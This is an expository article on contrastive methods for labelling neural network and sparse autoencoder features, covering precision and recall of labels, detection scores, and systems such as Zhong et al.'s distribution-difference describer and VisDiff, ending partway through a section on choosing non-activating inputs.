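# Contrastive methods for proposing what a neural network feature represents

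## Features, labels and why top-activating examples are not enough

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Contrastive methods compare inputs that make one of the numbers large with inputs that leave it at or near zero, and look for a description of what separates the two groups. The more common practice is to look only at the inputs that make the number large, but those inputs alone can't rule out a description that also fits inputs where the number is near zero.

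### Features, activations and labels

A neuron's *activation* is the single number it computes from the values it receives. Researchers also compute weighted combinations of neurons' activations, which correspond to directions in the space of all the neurons' values. A *feature* here means any neuron or direction whose activation can be measured on any input. On text, a feature has one activation per token (a word or a piece of a word), and researchers often assign the highest of these to the whole passage. An *activating input* is one on which the activation exceeds a stated threshold, and a group of these is the *positive set*. The *comparison set* comes from inputs on which the activation is zero or close to zero.

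Single neurons make awkward subjects, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Much current work therefore studies the features of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

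$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

where $x$ is the vector of the model's activations at one token, ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and $z$ has far more entries than $x$. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The squared term penalises a bad reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the other term pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. SAE features are also rare events: Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the share of contexts in which a given one is active at less than 0.01%.

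Training produces features without names. A *label* is a short natural-language hypothesis about what activates a feature. Writing 16 million labels by hand is impractical, so an *explainer*, a language model (or a vision-language model for images), writes them from examples.

### The standard procedure

Labelling began with a fixed vocabulary. *Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau and colleagues, compared neurons in image models with Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the method, which marks the image regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%, compares them with the regions labelled for each concept, and accepts a concept if the overlap divided by the combined area exceeds 0.04. As *CoSy* (2024) notes,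 this method could only assign concepts already in the annotated data. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues dropped the fixed vocabulary and had GPT-4 write labels for neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. OpenAI's announcement of the work, under the same title, reported 307,200 labelled neurons, of which over 1,000 (about 1,700, by a later count) had labels scoring at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, GPT-4 wrote its labels without a check that the overlap measure had provided, which lowered a concept's score for every region where the concept was present but the neuron was inactive.

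The 2023 procedure of summarising top-activating examples is still used, with modifications. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a prominent approach. It has three steps.

1. Run the network over a large body of text and record the feature's activations. In the original work, according to the class notes of Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, this meant 50,000 texts, from which the 20 with the highest activations went forward.
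2. Show those texts to the explainer, with the active tokens marked, and prompt it for a short description. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gave an example of the format in a blog post of July 2024. The marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and a reader can guess that the label ought to mention idioms.
3. Score the label. Bills and colleagues gave it to another copy of GPT-4, which predicted the activation at each token of some test texts, and took the correlation between predicted and real activations.

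Later versions vary the sampling. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer receives up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range of non-zero activations. All of these examples activate the feature. Inputs that don't activate it are used only for scoring, after the explainer has written its explanation.

### What the positive set cannot settle

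*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a feature that responds to cartons. People often photograph cats sitting in cartons, so the top-activating images are full of cats. An explainer that sees only those images may well label the feature "cat". Each image contains both a cat and a carton, so both labels fit and nothing in the set favours one over the other.

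Suppose the feature does respond to cartons. Three kinds of image and three candidate labels then line up as follows.

| Image | Feature | "cat" | "carton" | "cat in a carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in a carton | active | true | true | true |
| Empty carton | active | false | true | false |
| Cat on a sofa | silent | true | false | false |

If every positive example shows a cat in a carton, the feature could represent "cat", "carton" or "cat in a carton". A cat on a sofa that doesn't activate the feature rules out "cat", but distinguishing the other two labels requires testing an empty carton. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that "cat in a carton" could be the true concept in a case like this. If it is, the feature wouldn't activate on the empty carton either.

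An empty carton might turn up among the top images by luck, and a larger or more varied positive set makes this more likely. Activating inputs can therefore correct some labels, since each input refutes any label that is false of it. But they can't refute a label that is too broad, because such a label is true of all of them. For example, "household object" and "photograph" fit every image of a carton, with or without a cat.

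Sampling the positive set differently moves the error around without removing it. Paulo and colleagues compared sampling schemes on more than 500 features, testing each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. Labels written from the top examples alone were concise and good at rejecting non-activating texts, but they missed many of the texts that activate the feature weakly. Labels written from the whole range of activation strengths covered more of those and tended to be too vague. Meng and colleagues make the more general complaint that such labels describe what the examples have in common, which need not be what the feature represents. (Their own remedy is a model that reads the feature's direction with no examples at all, though they train it on filtered labels that came from top-activating texts.)

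### Precision and recall

These errors have standard names. Write $d$ for a label, and treat it as a yes-or-no prediction about whether an input activates the feature. Then

$$\text{recall} = P(d \text{ true} \mid \text{active}), \qquad \text{precision} = P(\text{active} \mid d \text{ true}).$$

A label's recall is the share of activating inputs that it fits, and its precision is the share of inputs it fits that activate the feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. The label "pet" has a recall and precision of 1, "animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and "dog" has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1. The paper also shows that a very common test, in which people look at highly activating images and say whether the label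 fits, measures only recall, so "animal" does as well on it as "pet".

The best-known text example comes from a neuron in the study by Bills and colleagues, which credits Leo Gao with finding it and first noticing that the labels were overly broad. The neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" still scored high. In EleutherAI's version, a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad for this feature, with high recall but low precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it misses "won't", which gives it high precision but low recall.

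Suppose a corpus has a million passages, and 1,000 of them contain "stop". In 30 of those, "stop" follows "don't", and in 20 it follows "won't". The feature is active on only these 50 passages. The broad label, "stop", fits all 50, so its recall is 1, but it also fits 950 passages where the feature is inactive, so its precision is 0.05. The narrow label, "stop" after "don't", fits 30 of the 50 and no other passages, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6.

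Public databases do contain broad labels. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a feature of Google's Gemma 2 model that Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their labels, described as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML buttons, written to fit that label, produced an activation of zero. A sentence about Dart, the programming language behind the Flutter toolkit, produced 135.5, well above the highest activation on record for the feature, 80.6. He and colleagues chose the case to promote their method, and one sentence that doesn't activate the feature is weak evidence about a label's precision. Still, an input that fits the label without activating the feature is the right kind of evidence, and no collection of top-activating texts contains one.

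### How a broad label gets a good score

Scoring labels on non-activating inputs as well as activating ones ought to catch the problem. The usual measure is the *detection score*. A judge, normally another language model, receives only the label and a shuffled mix of activating and non-activating inputs, and the score is how well it tells them apart. EleutherAI drew five activating texts from each tenth of the activation range and twenty random non-activating ones, then showed them to the judge five at a time. Researchers also use the score as a filter. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trained a language model to answer questions about activations, kept only SAE labels that scored above 80%, or about 15,000 of the 65,000 features in each layer's dictionary.

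Randomly chosen silent inputs rarely reveal that a label is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each label on up to 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones, with a separate test on harder negatives. In the invented corpus, only about one silent passage in a thousand contains "stop", so a random draw of 50 will contain none about 95% of the time. In those draws, a judge who applies the broad label correctly makes no mistakes, while the same judge using the narrow label misses all 20 of the "won't stop" passages. The random test therefore catches the label that is too narrow but usually misses the one that is too broad. EleutherAI acknowledges this limitation in its own scores, calling randomly sampled counterexamples a weak signal for precision.

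Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, made the same argument about the scores of Bills and colleagues, which were based on five top-activating and five random texts. They drew 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, and they also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in another about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

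In their audit, Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, and a stricter threshold would probably have raised recall because the explainer had seen only the strongest activations. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the original scores and their own measure, which combines precision and recall. But every neuron in the sample had already scored 0.8 or more, and correlations tend to shrink when the range is that narrow. The low precision is harder to attribute to these choices. On average, about a third of the inputs that fit one of the best-scoring labels did not activate the neuron.

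### The contrastive goal

What a good label has to achieve is then easy to state. Find a description $d$ for which

$$r = P(d \text{ true} \mid \text{active}) \text{ is high} \quad\text{and}\quad f = P(d \text{ true} \mid \text{inactive}) \text{ is low}.$$

The quantity $r$ is recall. Precision follows from $r$, $f$ and the share $\pi$ of inputs that activate the feature, by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

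Because $\pi$ is tiny for an SAE feature, $f$ must be even smaller for a label to have high precision. In the "stop" corpus, $\pi$ is 0.00005 and the broad label's $f$ is only about 0.00095, yet this yields the precision of 0.05 computed above. To reach a precision of 0.9 with perfect recall, a label could be true of at most five silent passages in the million.

The top-activating examples give no information about $f$. Estimating it requires inputs on which the feature is inactive, and the estimate depends heavily on which inputs are used. The label "the word *stop*" is true of one in a thousand of the inactive passages in the corpus, but it is true of every inactive passage that contains "stop", and a dozen of those would be enough to show that the label is too broad.

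Contrastive methods use silent inputs, which do not activate the feature, while the label is still being chosen. Some show the explainer both activating and silent inputs, then have a second model check its proposed labels on further inputs. Bouanani and colleagues also subtract what the two sets share from a numerical summary of the images, which changes the label from "cat" to "carton". Such methods are likely to become more necessary. Gao and colleagues observe that as autoencoders get larger, their features become sparser and more specific, and overly broad labels become a more severe problem.

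## Asking a language model how two sets differ

Many people outside interpretability want a description that is true of one set of texts and false of another. Someone studying public opinion might ask how this year's tweets differ from last year's, and an engineer might ask how the texts a model receives in use differ from those in its training data. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) treated all such questions as one task and built a system for it. One language model, the *proposer*, reads a few texts from each set and proposes descriptions of the difference. A second model, the *verifier*, checks every description on many more texts. The proposer has the same job as the explainer in feature labelling. The models of 2022 are long out of date, so the scores below are only of historical interest, but later systems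 have kept most of the design.

### A description as a classifier

Call the positive set $D_1$ and the comparison set $D_0$. A hypothesis is a short string $s$, such as "is longer in sentence length", together with a function that compares two texts:

$$h_s(x_1, x_0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if people consider } x_1 \text{ more } s \text{ than } x_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In practice "people" means a majority vote among crowdworkers. The quality of a hypothesis is its *classification accuracy*,

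$$\mathrm{CA}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim D_0,\; x_1 \sim D_1}\left[h(x_1, x_0)\right].$$

CA is the chance that the description picks out the text from $D_1$ when given one random text from each set. Because the function compares two texts, it can handle properties that come in degrees, like length or optimism, without a cut-off.

This turns the search for a description into ordinary machine learning, except that nobody can try every possible string and paying crowdworkers to judge every candidate is expensive. The explainer therefore proposes a limited set of candidates, and the verifier judges them in place of crowdworkers.

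### Proposing and checking

Zhong and colleagues used GPT-3 as the explainer. Its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens, so they gave it five texts from each set, followed by the words "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1" for GPT-3 to complete. Without constraints, it tended to write completions like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This contains two claims, and the second is about a whole group, whereas the verifier checks individual texts. So they barred GPT-3 from producing words such as "group" and cut each completion at the first comma or full stop.

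Five random texts can misrepresent a set, particularly when the two sets overlap. To find better examples, the researchers trained a classifier (RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model) to predict which set a text came from. They then drew prompts from the 5% of texts it classified most confidently, from the top 20%, and from all of them. Ten random draws at each level, with two completions per draw, gave 60 candidates.

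If this filter were used on a feature, the most clearly separable texts would probably resemble the top-activating ones, and an explainer that saw only these clear cases might describe something narrower than the whole set. A third of the candidates came from unfiltered draws, which reduces this risk.

The verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It received the two texts and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" Let $V(s, x_1, x_0)$ be 1 if it answered "yes" with $x_1$ as sentence A, and 0 otherwise. The score for the pair is

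$$\hat{h}_s(x_1, x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(s, x_1, x_0) - V(s, x_0, x_1) + 1\right).$$

The second $V$ is for the same question with the texts swapped. If the verifier outputs "yes" in both orders, the pair adds ½ to the score instead of 1, so a bias toward "yes" can't raise a description's rank. Zhong and colleagues averaged this score over 400 random pairs for each candidate and kept the five candidates with the highest averages.

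Most feature labels are simply true or false of a text, and for those the formula reduces to the familiar $r$ and $f$, the shares of $D_1$ and $D_0$ that fit the description. A perfect verifier answers "yes" in the first order only if the description is true of $x_1$ and false of $x_0$, which has probability $r(1-f)$. In the swapped order the probability is $f(1-r)$. One minus the other is $r - f$, so the average score is

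$$\frac{1 + r - f}{2}.$$

This expression does not depend on $\pi$, the share of all inputs that activate the feature, but precision depends on it heavily. In the invented corpus, the broad label "the word *stop*" has $r = 1$ and $f \approx 0.00095$ and scores 0.9995. The narrow label "*stop* after *don't*" has $r = 0.6$ and $f = 0$ and scores 0.8. The method therefore ranks a label with a precision of 0.05 above one with a precision of 1. The correct label, "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", scores 1, but with 400 random pairs it would tie with the broad one about two times in three, because the sample would contain no silent passage with the word "stop".

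### Training on invented differences

No training data existed for either job, so Zhong and colleagues made some. They wrote ten hypotheses, had GPT-3 suggest more, and ended up with 302. Some were shallow, such as "contains the word 'yay' at the end", while others required more understanding of the text, such as "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then wrote 15 texts for each hypothesis. The researchers gave it a list of forbidden words so that it wouldn't just write "I love school" for "loves school". Three crowdworkers voted on whether each text matched its hypothesis, and the researchers wrote more by hand for any hypothesis with fewer than five passing texts.

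They also needed texts that did not fit the hypothesis. For "talks about microwaves", any text written for another hypothesis would work. But a random text fairly often satisfies "uses past tense", so for hypotheses like this they wrote an opposing one ("uses future tense") and used its texts. The explainer learned to produce the hypothesis from five fitting and five non-fitting texts, and the verifier learned to tell the two kinds apart.

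### What each part contributed

The test used 54 existing classification tasks on topics, grammar, political stance and so on. Each came with one or more human descriptions of its positive class. The researchers compared each system's five best descriptions with the human ones, without knowing which system had written them. They gave an A for the same meaning, a B for something close ("is about sports team" for "is about sports"), a C for something correlated but different ("people need shelter" for "there is an earthquake"), and a D for something unrelated. Each task counts once, under its best rating.

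| System | A | B | C | D | A or B, best of five | A or B, top description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175B explainer, tuned, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% | 59% |
| 13B explainer, tuned, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% | 44% |
| 13B explainer, untuned, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% | 20% |
| 13B explainer, untuned, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% | 6% |
| Only the 302 training hypotheses, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% | 13% |

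In the 13B rows, adding the verifier to an untuned explainer raised close matches from 7% to 31%. The explainer hadn't changed, so it must already have been producing usable descriptions among the bad ones. Tuning the explainer raised the figure to 61%, and using the larger model raised it to 76%. The last row is a control for memorisation. If the tuned explainer had merely been repeating its training hypotheses, a system restricted to those hypotheses would have done about as well, but it reached only 19%. That system still received 21 C ratings. A fixed list often contains something correlated with the right answer, which is a reason to be wary of methods that label features from a fixed vocabulary.

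Zhong and colleagues never systematically tested the tuned explainer without the verifier, so they measured the gain from verification only on the untuned model. They report that the tuned explainer still sometimes wrote hypotheses that were unrelated or focused on a single text, and that the verifier helped remove them.

The last column is closer to how people use feature labels, since a feature normally gets only one label. The best system's first choice earned an A on only 13 tasks, but one of its top two choices did on 26, so the verifier often ranked an equivalent of the human description second. This is consistent with another check, in which verifiers given the human description itself had accuracies well below 1. Some failures were nonsensical. For questions that ask about an entity, the best of the five descriptions was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

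### Differences that are real but unintended

Two of the six D ratings for the best system are arguably successes. Both involve SUBJ, a dataset of sentences labeled subjective or objective. The system described the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews and the "objective" class as plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues reread the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that its creators had in fact built the classes from 5,000 review snippets on Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on IMDb. At least four later papers had used the dataset as a general test of subjectivity. Counting both descriptions as matches would raise the 76% to 80%. These cases show a limit of the benchmark, which scores a description by how well it matches the name someone gave the class, even if that name is wrong.

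The system found similar shortcuts elsewhere. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first or contradict it. Given only the second sentences, the system reported that the contradictions contain negative statements. Earlier work had shown that some models predict a contradiction whenever "not" or "never" appears. In a collection of text messages, the system reported that the spam had more hyperlinks. To test whether this affected a classifier that was 99% accurate on that dataset, the researchers gave it ten of their own work messages containing links. It classified all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed.

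The comparison showed only that the spam had more hyperlinks, which was true however any classifier worked. Removing the links showed that this classifier relied on them. The same problem arises with features. If most of a feature's activating texts happen to come from film reviews, "is a quote from a film review" will separate the two sets very well, but the feature may be responding to something else, such as praise. The researchers in these three cases wanted to find accidental properties of the data, whereas someone labelling a feature wants to avoid them. High classification accuracy doesn't show whether a description names such a property or what the feature responds to.

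### Neurons as a motivating example

Zhong and colleagues open the paper by asking which inputs trigger a neuron. They propose letting $D_1$ be the inputs that trigger it and $D_0$ all other inputs, and an illustration shows "is military-related" as a possible answer. However, they did not run this comparison. All 54 benchmark tasks are labelled text datasets, the applications are to datasets and text clusters, and they mention neurons again only in the discussion, in a list of questions that the framework could help with.

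The closest they came was labelling clusters. They grouped 9,992 sentences from Wikipedia into 64 clusters by the similarity of their embeddings (an *embedding* is a vector that represents a text or image so that similar content lies close together). They compared ten of the clusters, one at a time, with all the other sentences. For each of the ten, one of the researchers read 20 sentences from the cluster, wrote a description, and picked the best of the system's five descriptions. Crowdworkers judged the descriptions, and the system's had an average classification accuracy of 0.80, against 0.77 for the researcher's.

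That result is less encouraging than it sounds, because an expert had chosen the winner from five. Clusters are also probably easier to describe than neurons, because an algorithm built them to contain similar sentences. No single short description can cover a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a short sentence may not capture a difference with several parts, and suggest combining hypotheses as future work.

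### Separating validity from relevance

Two large sets of text usually differ in many ways, and most of the differences won't interest the person asking. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, gave the system a written goal and scored its answers on two separate criteria. *Validity* is whether the difference is real:

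$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h, x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h, x)],$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two collections and $T(h,x)$, between 0 and 1, is how certain three crowdworkers are on average that description $h$ is true of text $x$. This is $r - f$ again, with graded judgements. Descriptions now apply to one text at a time, as feature labels do. *Relevance* is whether the difference bears on the goal, on a scale from 0 to 2.

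A description can have perfect validity and still be useless. For example, "achieves higher scores" is true of every essay in a high-scoring set and none in a low-scoring set, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn how the two sets differ in style. The equivalent for a feature would be "text that activates this feature".

To measure the effect of the goal, Zhong and colleagues had a language model generate 300 pairs of collections that differed in two ways. For example, the first collection might be mostly about sport and entirely in English, and the second mostly about art and entirely in French. If the goal was to compare topics, only "is sports-related" counted as correct, although the language difference was larger. With GPT-4 as the explainer, accuracy was 27% with both the goal and the verifier, 15% without the goal, 8% without the verifier, and 5% with neither. The 15% is a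 poor measure of how often the system without a goal gave true answers, because a true answer such as "is in English" was marked wrong. The 27% is more concerning because that system was given the goal.

The researchers also collected 675 real pairs, containing 4.4 million texts in all, and set aside half of each collection for checking. On a sample of 100 problems, 79% of hypotheses written with the goal were fully relevant, compared with 52% of those written without it. The full system produced 3,296 findings. Having people check them all would have cost too much, so the researchers picked 21 that seemed likely to be confirmed, and 13 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. One was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline.

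The automatic verifier overestimated validity relative to crowdworkers for all five findings that the main text reports, by factors of 1.4 to 3. For legroom, it estimated a validity of 0.38, while the crowdworkers' estimate was 0.16. The crowdworkers replaced a language model as judge, and they judged fresh texts instead of the ones on which the system had selected its hypotheses. Either change could explain the gap. A validity of 0.16 means that the description fits 16 more texts in every hundred on one side than on the other, which is far below what a feature label needs.

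For feature labelling, a goal is a simple way to exclude differences known to be uninteresting, for example by telling the explainer to ignore the length or source of the texts. It won't exclude an accidental difference that sounds relevant. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their system finds correlations. Women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did, but they note that this could be simply because women mention people of any kind more often. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends user guidance by conditioning hypotheses on other variables that the researcher names.

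### From text to images

In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted the design to images in a four-step system called VisDiff.

1. Draw 20 images from each set, and have BLIP-2, a vision-language model, write a caption for every one.
2. Give both groups of captions to GPT-4, and ask for ten concepts that are more likely to be true of the first group.
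3. Repeat this twice with new draws, and pool the candidates.
4. Score each candidate on all the images with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. An image's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the candidate's.

The ranking uses the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random image from the first set scores higher than a random image from the second. This is classification accuracy with CLIP's similarity in place of a human comparison. Scoring with CLIP also takes less compute than using a verifier that answers questions, because CLIP embeds each image once for all descriptions, while the verifier has to process every image again for each one. That difference would matter with millions of features to label.

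Dunlap and colleagues built a benchmark of 187 paired image sets. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences at three levels of difficulty, such as dogs versus cats playing in a park (easy), SUVs versus sedans on a road (medium), and people practising yoga versus people meditating in the mountains (hard). The researchers then retrieved 100 images for each sentence with Bing. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with altered or stylised versions. GPT-4 graded each description 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average grade for the top description, then for the best of the top five.

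| Explainer | Verifier | Hard | Medium | Easy | ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on captions (VisDiff) | CLIP similarity | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
| GPT-4V on a grid of images | CLIP similarity | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.92 |
| BLIP-2 on subtracted embeddings | CLIP similarity | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.85 |
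| GPT-4 on captions | LLaVA, yes or no per image | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| GPT-4 on captions | Vicuna, yes or no per caption | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.42 / 0.70 |

The paper describes captions as the better input by a large margin, but this holds only against the weaker explainers. GPT-4V, which received the images directly, did better on the easy pairs and gave better first answers on the ImageNet variants. Captions also lose detail. The system failed to distinguish cupcakes with buttercream from cupcakes with fondant because the captions didn't mention the topping. In another case, GPT-4 proposed the repetition of the word "bonsai", which was a property of the captions and not of the images.

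The choice of verifier also mattered, because a poor one could make the results worse than having none. On the hard pairs, GPT-4's own ordering, with no verifier, scored 0.54 for the top description and 0.68 for the best of five. CLIP raised these scores to 0.61 and 0.80, but the two yes-or-no verifiers lowered the score for the top description to 0.38 and 0.31. Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its continuous scores. This seems right, because yes-or-no answers can't separate several candidates that are all true of most images in one set and few in the other.

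GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's pairs, proposed the answers and graded them, which looks circular. This is less worrying because its grades on 200 sampled answers correlated at 0.80 with the average of four human annotators' grades, and using GPT-3.5 instead to propose answers lowered the score on hard pairs only from 0.61 to 0.60. Human annotators, who could write up to five differences per pair, included the recorded one 76% of the time, so some of these pairs are difficult for people too.

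The method also tolerates impure sets, which matters for features, because any activation threshold puts some inputs on the wrong side. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the two sets of each hard pair, the top score fell from 0.63 to 0.49. (The unswapped figure differs slightly from the table because it comes from a separate experiment with three runs.)

Their five applications compared datasets, classifiers, the errors of a classifier, two image generators, and memorable with forgettable photographs. None involved a neuron. For the errors, the system proposed that two ImageNet classifiers did worse on images with people in them. The researchers then used a separate object detector to find such images. The classifiers were less accurate on them by about three percentage points, which is a small difference for a top-ranked description.

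### What later systems changed

Researchers no longer have to choose five texts to fit a 2,048-token limit. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 1,000 texts at a time and asked it for correlations in the dataset. But longer prompts have not made the answers dependable. When the team planted a few correlations in a set of 1,000 texts, whether the model found them depended on the order of the texts, even with randomness in its output turned off. VisDiff had shown a milder form of this problem, with accuracy rising up to 20 captions per set and then falling. The verifier was introduced to work around short prompts, but it is still needed now that prompts can be much longer.

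Improvement on VisDiff's own benchmark has been modest. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) replaces the captions with a detailed account of each set. The system asks questions about ten random images, forms a hypothesis about the set ("the desert is golden yellow"), and also tries more general versions of it ("a warm colour") from WordNet, a database of related words. It keeps the most specific version that CLIP confirms on at least 80% of the images. It decides whether an image fits by comparing the concept with its siblings in WordNet, so each account already involves a small contrast before the two sets are compared. With these accounts as input, VisDiff's explainer and verifier scored 0.90, 0.77 and 0.66 for the top description on easy, medium and hard pairs, up from 0.88, 0.75 and 0.61. With 50 pairs at each level, the largest gain amounts to two or three pairs. Riccio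 and colleagues had also used 15 pairs from the same benchmark to choose between versions of their system. Part of the gain may come from the newer language model that wrote the accounts.

Other work in 2026 applied the method to specialised fields, where a general-purpose benchmark is little help. *RadDiff* (2026) compares sets of radiology images and includes 57 pairs whose differences experts have validated. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) compares sets of driving images. It describes MetaShift, an older collection, as suitable for testing because its differences are annotated, although Dunlap and colleagues had found significant noise in it.

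Checks on the proposed descriptions have become stricter. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares texts from two versions of a language model, such as before and after a change to it. As in methods from 2022, it first prompts a language model with texts from both versions and asks for a short description of how they differ. A judge then receives the description and a single text that wasn't used to write it, without being told which version produced the text, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The paper tests whether the scores for the two versions differ, and corrects for the number of descriptions tested, since some would pass by chance.

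Jiang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, using SAE features that already had labels to describe how datasets differ. One language model read all the texts, and for each feature they calculated the share of texts in each dataset that activated it. The difference between the two shares is again $r - f$, where a text counts if it activates the feature. A language model then summarised the features with the largest differences. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in a question more often than nine other models. The method used between about an eighth and half as many tokens as their two language-model baselines, and found larger differences on average.

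Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, dispute part of that advantage. They improved the plain language-model approach and found it performed about as well as an SAE-based method and typically produced more abstract descriptions. Jiang and colleagues had noticed the same difference in abstraction, with SAE features giving specific behaviours such as "asking clarifying question" and language models giving broad ones such as "flawed reasoning". Which kind of description is better for comparing models depends on what the reader wants to know. For labelling a feature, broad descriptions are a concern because they tend to have low precision.

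Any such use of features depends on their labels. Jiang and colleagues label SAE features with the explainer half of the 2022 recipe, without a verifier to rank competing labels for the same feature. They give a language model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten random phrases that don't, and ask what the activating ones have in common. The contrast is also weak, because ten random non-activating phrases will seldom include a near miss, such as another use of "stop".

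## Choosing the inputs that do not activate the feature

A sparse feature is inactive on almost all inputs, so there are millions of non-activating inputs to choose from, but the explainer's prompt has room for only a few dozen. Some researchers leave non-activating inputs out, and others draw them at random. A third option is to use *hard negatives*, non-activating inputs chosen because they resemble the activating ones. Researchers usually find one by taking an activating input and looking up its nearest non-activating neighbour in an embedding space. A generative model can also produce *counterfactual inputs*, versions of an input in which one property has changed.

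### What each choice can rule out

A silent input refutes a label only if the label is true of it. With random inputs, this is a matter of luck. If a label fits a share $f$ of all silent inputs, then $n$ random ones contain at least one counterexample with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A random sample of 15 inputs that do not activate the feature has a 95% chance of including at least one that fits the label only if the label fits at least 18% of all such inputs. With a sample of 25, the threshold is 11%. Labels such as "photograph" or "a sentence in English" are that broad, but "the word *stop*" fits so few inputs that the sample would almost never include one that counts against it.

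Random non-activating inputs are more useful when the collection is narrow. If every text is a chest X-ray report, an explainer that sees only activating texts might reasonably answer "chest X-ray reports". A single report that does not activate the feature would show that this answer is too broad.

Nearest neighbours are meant to catch labels with a small $f$. Among images that don't activate the feature, the one most like a cat in a carton is probably a cat somewhere else, which refutes the label "cat". But the embedding model determines what counts as similar. On text, the nearest neighbour of "don't stop" might be "keep going", which means the same thing but doesn't contain the word "stop", so it would not refute the broad label "stop". A real neighbour also differs from the original in several ways at once. A cat on a sofa, for example, differs in having a sofa instead of a carton, and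 perhaps also in its coat and the lighting, and the explainer might name any of these differences.

A counterfactual input ideally changes only one property of the activating input, for example by showing the same cat in the same room without the carton. If the feature does not activate on the new image, that refutes every label for something the two images share. The options compare as follows for a feature that responds to cartons.

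| Comparison set | Typical silent image | "photograph" | "cat" | "cat in a carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | survives | survives | survives |
| Random | a bus in the rain | ruled out | usually survives | survives |
| Nearest neighbours | a cat on a sofa | ruled out | ruled out | survives |
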